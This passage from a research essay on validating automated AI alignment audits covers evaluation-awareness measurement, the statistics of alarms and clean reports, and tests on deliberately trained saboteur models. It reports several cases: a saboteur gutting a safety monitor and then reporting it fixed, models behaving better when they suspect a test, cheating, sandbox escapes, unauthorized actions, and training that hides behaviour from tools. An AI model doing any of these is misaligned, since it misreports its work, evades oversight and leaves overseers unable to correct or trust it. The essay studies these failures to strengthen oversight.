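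The deception features were still meaningful. They became active after the model answered, when the NLA's text described a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the number came from the earlier calculation, but that the model then recognized its report as misleading. An auditor who relied only on the feature labels would have noticed the deception but misunderstood its cause.

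The attribution graph is useful here because it traces influence on the output, while an NLA only describes an activation. But the graph is also built from learned features and covers only one episode. The explanation could be tested on many more episodes. If it is right, the model should report the tool's wrong answer when a problem is too hard for the model to solve while reading it.

### Evaluation awareness

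Researchers can't directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they can't compare an NLA's text with the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken this belief, and checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction.

For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, had the NLA describe them, and used a grader to look for signs that the model recognized a test. A single positive description was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions that they had marked by hand. They tried three manipulations:

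- Tests and real use: measured awareness was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts also counted as aware, but both were about designing evaluations.
- Steering: the researchers made a vector from the difference between a prompt that says the model is undergoing testing and a matched prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
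- Realistic rewrites: Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. Measured awareness never rose, though several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

Each result has another possible explanation. The NLA might detect text that looks like a test even if the target model infers nothing from it, which would explain both the differences between tests and real use and the effect of the rewrites. That explanation fits the steering results less well, because the prompts stayed the same. But the steering vector came from a prompt about testing, so the NLA may have been describing what the researchers added. Neither explanation accounts for all three results, so the three experiments together are more convincing than any one alone.

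Even so, the results show only that the measure tends to rise and fall with the model's belief. It would pass these tests whether the belief rose from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. Checking that the measure is calibrated, meaning that it gives the right number, would require cases where researchers already know how confident the model is.

The number also depends on how many tokens are sampled from each transcript, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's tokens have a description that counts as aware. If these tokens are scattered at random, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them in 22% of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), and a sample of 200 will do so in 63%, even though the model's belief is the same. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't mean that the model was 26% confident, or that it recognized the test on exactly 26% of the problems.

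Comparisons between evaluations can also mislead when their responses differ greatly in length. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, measured awareness of the test was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. The model mentioned its suspicion in a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, so a random sample of tokens could easily miss it, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no awareness. It is safer to compare the same evaluation under two conditions.

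Anthropic also tested whether these internal representations affect behaviour. In its automated audits, suppressing one of four vectors related to evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing random vectors had much less effect. This might mean that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. But Anthropic suggests in the system card that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would help in real conversations too.

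### How much one alarm tells an auditor

Even a tool that is right fairly often can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. As an invented illustration, suppose that 5% of models have a certain hidden behaviour, and that a tool raises an alarm on 50% of models with the behaviour and 10% of models without it. Among 1,000 models, 50 have the behaviour, and 25 of them set off the alarm. Of the other 950, 95 also set it off. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore:

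25 / (25 + 95) ≈ 21%

Now suppose that a second method has the same error rates and also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it will flag half of the 25 affected models and a tenth of the 95 clean ones:

12.5 / (12.5 + 9.5) ≈ 57%

Two methods are independent here if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true of correct detections. If the auditor instead reruns the first tool and it repeats its errors, all 120 models set off the alarm again and the chance remains 21%. Many pairs of methods fall between these two cases. If the second method also gives false alarms on 30% of the clean models that the first one flagged, the chance rises to only about 30%.

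| Evidence | Chance that the model has the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 5% |
| One alarm | 21% |
| A second alarm from a rerun that repeats the same errors | 21% |
| A second alarm from a partly independent method | 30% |
| A second alarm from an independent method | 57% |

In the Russian case, the NLA and the SAE feature are only partly independent because both use activations from the same model. The training data search doesn't use activations, so its errors should have less in common with theirs.

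Rerunning an audit helps when its errors are due to chance. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used agents to detect customers who fine-tune a company's model to make it harmful. The agents had access to the training data and to the models before and after fine-tuning. Single audits caught 5.6% of harmful cases at a threshold that produced no false alarms. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further, the share caught rose to 49.4%.

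The illustration's detection rate of 50% is close to the average Sheshadri and colleagues found on the easiest group of *AuditBench* models. If we replaced it with their average of 22.2% on the hardest group, a single alarm would mean only a 10% chance that the behaviour is real. But *AuditBench* has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

Egler and colleagues did include harmless models. With a full set of tools, their agent caught 56.2% of harmful cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If both rates held in the illustration, a model that raised an alarm would have a 75% chance of being harmful. However, the 1% comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models, and the researchers measured it on the same audits they used to set the threshold for raising an alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance would be 37%.

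Some of the high scores for harmless models were partly justified. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Auditors therefore have to decide what counts as clean before they measure false alarms. They also need enough clean models for the measurement to be informative. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that a backdoor detector, which looks for hidden triggers in a model, raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models.

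### Cost, and when to act on a lead

Auditors rarely have time for every check. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, received one early version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It said in the system card that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

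Many checks are inexpensive. Random and shuffled controls usually need no retraining, and some reuse activations the researchers have already recorded. A full CHIVE investigation, with 5 to 15 prompt edits, costs about $1 to $2. Building an attribution graph takes more work, and retraining a large model to confirm the cause of one behaviour may not be worth the expense.

How much validation a lead needs depends on what the auditor plans to do with it. If p is the chance that the finding is true, acting on it is worthwhile when:

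p × cost of ignoring a real problem > (1 − p) × cost of acting on a false alarm

If a finding has a 21% chance of being correct, acting on it is justified only when ignoring a real problem would be at least 3.8 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. Searching the training data for translated prompts easily meets that standard, since a wrong guess wastes only some staff time. Delaying a release over a false alarm does far more harm, so it requires either stronger evidence or a much more serious potential problem.

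Very weak leads can be worth acting on if the response has little downside. Munigety describes a hypothetical company that uses a monitor to catch errors in replies to customers, and assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. At those costs, checking a reply is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 0.8%. In the test of the backdoor detector, automatically "repairing" the 12 clean models lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points on average, which a developer might accept to remove a real backdoor.

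The standard should be higher for what an audit report states as fact. In the case of the misreported calculation, the deception features were a good reason to build an attribution graph, but they would have been poor grounds for reporting that the model had set out to lie.

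## What does it mean when an automated audit finds nothing?

When an audit finds nothing, the model is less likely to have a hidden problem. How much less likely depends on the audit's chance of finding a problem that exists. If an audit misses most problems, most models that have one will also get a clean report.

### How much one clean report is worth

Suppose again that 5% of models have a certain hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If d is the chance that the audit detects the behaviour in a model that has it, the chance that a model with a clean report still has it is:

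0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95]

On the *AuditBench* models that were hardest to audit, the agent built by Sheshadri and colleagues identified the planted behaviour in 22.2% of runs. If 50 out of 1,000 models had such a behaviour, an audit with that detection rate would catch about 11 of them. The other 39 would pass, as would the 950 clean models, so 3.9% of the models that passed (39 / 989) would still have the behaviour.

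| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of the behaviour after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A tool that never raises an alarm | 5.0% |
| 22.2% | Average on the hardest *AuditBench* models | 3.9% |
| 51.3% | Average on the easiest *AuditBench* models | 2.5% |
| 86.6% | The best tool on the easiest models | 0.7% |

An audit would need to detect 81% of cases to bring the chance down to 1%, and 98% to bring it down to 0.1%.

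The chance that remains after a clean report also depends on how likely auditors thought the behaviour was beforehand. If they started at 50%, a clean report lowers that to 44% at the lower average rate and 33% at the higher one. Developers therefore combine audits with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's alignment assessment as one of four grounds for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The others are its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the way it trained these particular models.

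False alarms make a clean report less informative. If the tool with the 22.2% detection rate also raised an alarm on 10% of clean models, a clean report would leave a 4.4% chance that the model has a problem, instead of 3.9%.

These figures are only illustrations, because *AuditBench*'s agent never reports that it found nothing. When it misses the planted behaviour, an auditor would see a list of wrong guesses.

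Detection rates could be lower in real audits than in *AuditBench*, where the agent knew there was something to find and narrow training may have made it easier to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an incident that Anthropic's own evaluations missed. An outside tester caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but acknowledged that its automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations involving several agents.

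Real audits could also do better than *AuditBench*'s agent, which was a small model with a limited budget and one extra tool at a time. Different methods work better for different behaviours. On models that defer to users who are wrong, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with transcripts from Petri, compared with 17 when it could only chat. On models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. An audit that ran both methods separately and pooled the results could catch more than either alone.

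### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

The best way to estimate a procedure's detection rate is to try it on models with a known problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) did this with a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage the company. The training examples came from a model with secret instructions to sabotage it. One of the three was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations. The two harmless models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

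An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur changed the monitor so that it no longer looked for deception or self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

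The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left them out of its summaries. The average scores didn't reveal them either, because all five models, including the harmless ones, sometimes behaved strangely. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Catching three out of three is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A procedure that caught only 37% of sabotaging models would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. With a 5% starting chance of sabotage and a 63% miss rate, a clean report would lower the chance to 3.2%. By the same reasoning, two harmless models without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. To show with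 95% confidence that the procedure misses fewer than 10% of sabotaging models, the researchers would have to catch 29 in a row.

Even this calculation assumes that the three saboteurs are a random sample of the models an auditor might face, but they shared a starting model and learned in similar ways. The researchers also had not trained them to evade an audit. Two of them learned from examples written by a model that was told to make its sabotage hard to notice, but some of those examples were blatant.

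A model that did only slightly worse work than it could would be much harder to catch, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively.

### Why a second clean report may add little

Repeating an audit adds evidence only if the runs can fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain behaviour, and an audit with a 22.2% detection rate finds nothing in ten separate runs. That probability would fall to 0.4% if each run had its own chance of finding the behaviour, but only to 3.9%, the same as after one run, if the runs all miss the same behaviours.

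Different runs and tools may miss the same things if the auditor and the target come from the same model family. If similar training has taught both that a certain action is normal, the auditor may not report it. *AuditBench* can't measure this effect because its auditor is Claude and its targets are versions of Llama. *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for a related bias, namely whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the newer models show little favouritism, but an impartial judge can still fail to recognize a problem.

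Different tools can also miss the same things if their developers tuned them on the same planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, all of which had SFT against confession and none of which had the stricter KTO training. Among document-trained models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those with SFT, but lowered it by 3.5 points on those with KTO. The tuning may have fitted the tools to one kind of target, or the KTO models may have been harder to audit. In either case, clean results from an SAE, an activation oracle and a steering vector should not count as three independent results if their developers chose the settings using the same few models.

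An audit is more informative if it includes an auditor from another company's model family and a tool developed on different behaviours. Researchers can measure how much these additions help by running all the methods on the same planted behaviours and counting how often they miss the same ones.

### Targets that suspect a test

If a target recognizes an audit and behaves well until it ends, the methods that depend on seeing bad behaviour will all fail. One of the saboteurs considered doing this when an employee without the necessary authority told it to release a model outside the company. In its reasoning, it mentioned its hidden goal and wrote that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could earn it more autonomy for later sabotage. It refused, so its written reasoning was the only evidence of its intent.

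Auditors may not be able to rely on such reasoning for long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection.

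Anthropic's latest system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, uses the model's internal state to measure whether it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

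Those percentages come from interpretability tools that can themselves be wrong. Even if they are accurate, cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. The audit may not lose 43% of its power, because a model that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognize a test would still misbehave visibly in many of the other transcripts. An audit is much less likely to catch a model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is in real use.

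*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If runs are independent, ten runs have a 98% chance of catching at least one case of cheating at the 34% rate, but only a 52% chance at the 7% rate.

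The author calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark. A low rate of cheating on obvious traps may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

When models suspect they are being tested, it is also harder to tell whether a newer model has really improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to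 the models' awareness of being evaluated.

### Training a model against a tool

Developers could try to remove bad behaviour by penalizing a model in training whenever an interpretability tool detects it, for example when an activation oracle reports that the model is planning to deceive someone. The model could reduce the penalty by planning less deception, or by representing the same plans in a way the oracle can't read. Either change would make the oracle's readings clean, so a clean reading would no longer help an auditor tell an honest model from one that had learned to evade the oracle.

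*AuditBench* includes a similar case, although its KTO training penalized the target models' written confessions rather than their internal states. This training made the models harder to audit on average, but all 56 models in the benchmark still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The training hid a sign of the behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. Sheshadri and colleagues intended this and included examples of the behaviour in the training data, so their results don't show how often training would do this by accident.

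This is the main argument for keeping some tools out of training. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 system card that, unless marked otherwise, its alignment evaluations don't use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as its training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also has a section on the risk of "Goodharting", where optimizing a measure makes it stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

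Developers can get a misleadingly clean audit by retraining until the tool finds nothing, even if they keep the tool out of the training objective. Suppose the tool detects a behaviour half the time, and after each detection the developers try a fix that doesn't work. They have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting a clean report within five audits, even though the behaviour is still there. An audit report should therefore list how many earlier versions the tool flagged and what the developers changed after each one.

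The opposing argument is that a tool used only for audits can detect a problem but can't remove it. Penalizing internal signs of deception could change a model in ways that training on its answers can't, particularly if the answers already look fine. Many experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) think training models to be easier to oversee could become central to AI oversight, but they disagree about whether the effects would carry over from training to real use.

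Whether developers should train against a detection tool or keep it for the audit depends on how often training removes the behaviour rather than hides it. Suppose 50 models have a hidden behaviour and the tool detects it in half of them. If developers keep the tool for the audit, they find 25 of the models and miss 25. If they train against it, the tool may no longer raise an alarm on any of the 50. Training leaves fewer bad models than the audit would miss only if it fixes more than 25. The developers can't tell how many it fixed by running the same tool again, and they lose the 25 alarms that could have helped them find the cause.

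A compromise is to train against some tools and keep others for the audit. This works only if a model that learns to evade the training tools doesn't also evade the audit tools. A model might evade both if they read the same layer. Researchers could test this by planting a behaviour in a model, training the model against one tool, and measuring how often another tool still detects the behaviour.

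### How to word a null result

When an audit finds no sabotage, the report should say "we did not find sabotage", not "the model does not sabotage". The Mythos 5.1 system card uses the more careful wording when it says that Anthropic's monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging". To interpret such a statement, readers also need to know where the auditors looked and how often their method finds known cases.

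Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The agents that gathered those transcripts had missed a set from models that also had internet access, so the scan could not find a fourth incident in one of the missing transcripts.

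Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known cases again is called a positive control, and it is good evidence that the search worked. But by the same calculation as for the saboteurs, a search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such incidents. All four also came from evaluations built by one partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

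UK AISI ran a similar check on a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed, using examples of cheating that people had already identified, and it describes its published counts as lower bounds. UK AISI also notes that its sabotage tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

The number of transcripts also limits what an audit can rule out. If sabotage appears in none of 2,100 independent transcripts, its true rate could be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 1,400 cases of sabotage. The upper bound is higher if the auditor misses some cases, and it applies only to conversations like those in the audit.

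A useful statement for an imaginary audit might read:

> We looked for sabotage in 2,100 test conversations and found none. The same procedure caught all three models we had trained to sabotage us openly, but it could still miss up to 63% of such models. We have not tried it on models trained to hide sabotage, and we did not test very long tasks or groups of agents. In 12% of conversations, the target's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, and we don't know how this affected its behaviour. Two earlier versions of the model triggered alarms, and we retrained it after each one. We did not train against any of the tools used in this audit.

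The people who decide whether to release the model then have to allow for problems the audit could have missed. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice already requires AI developers to include a safety margin for the limits of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.
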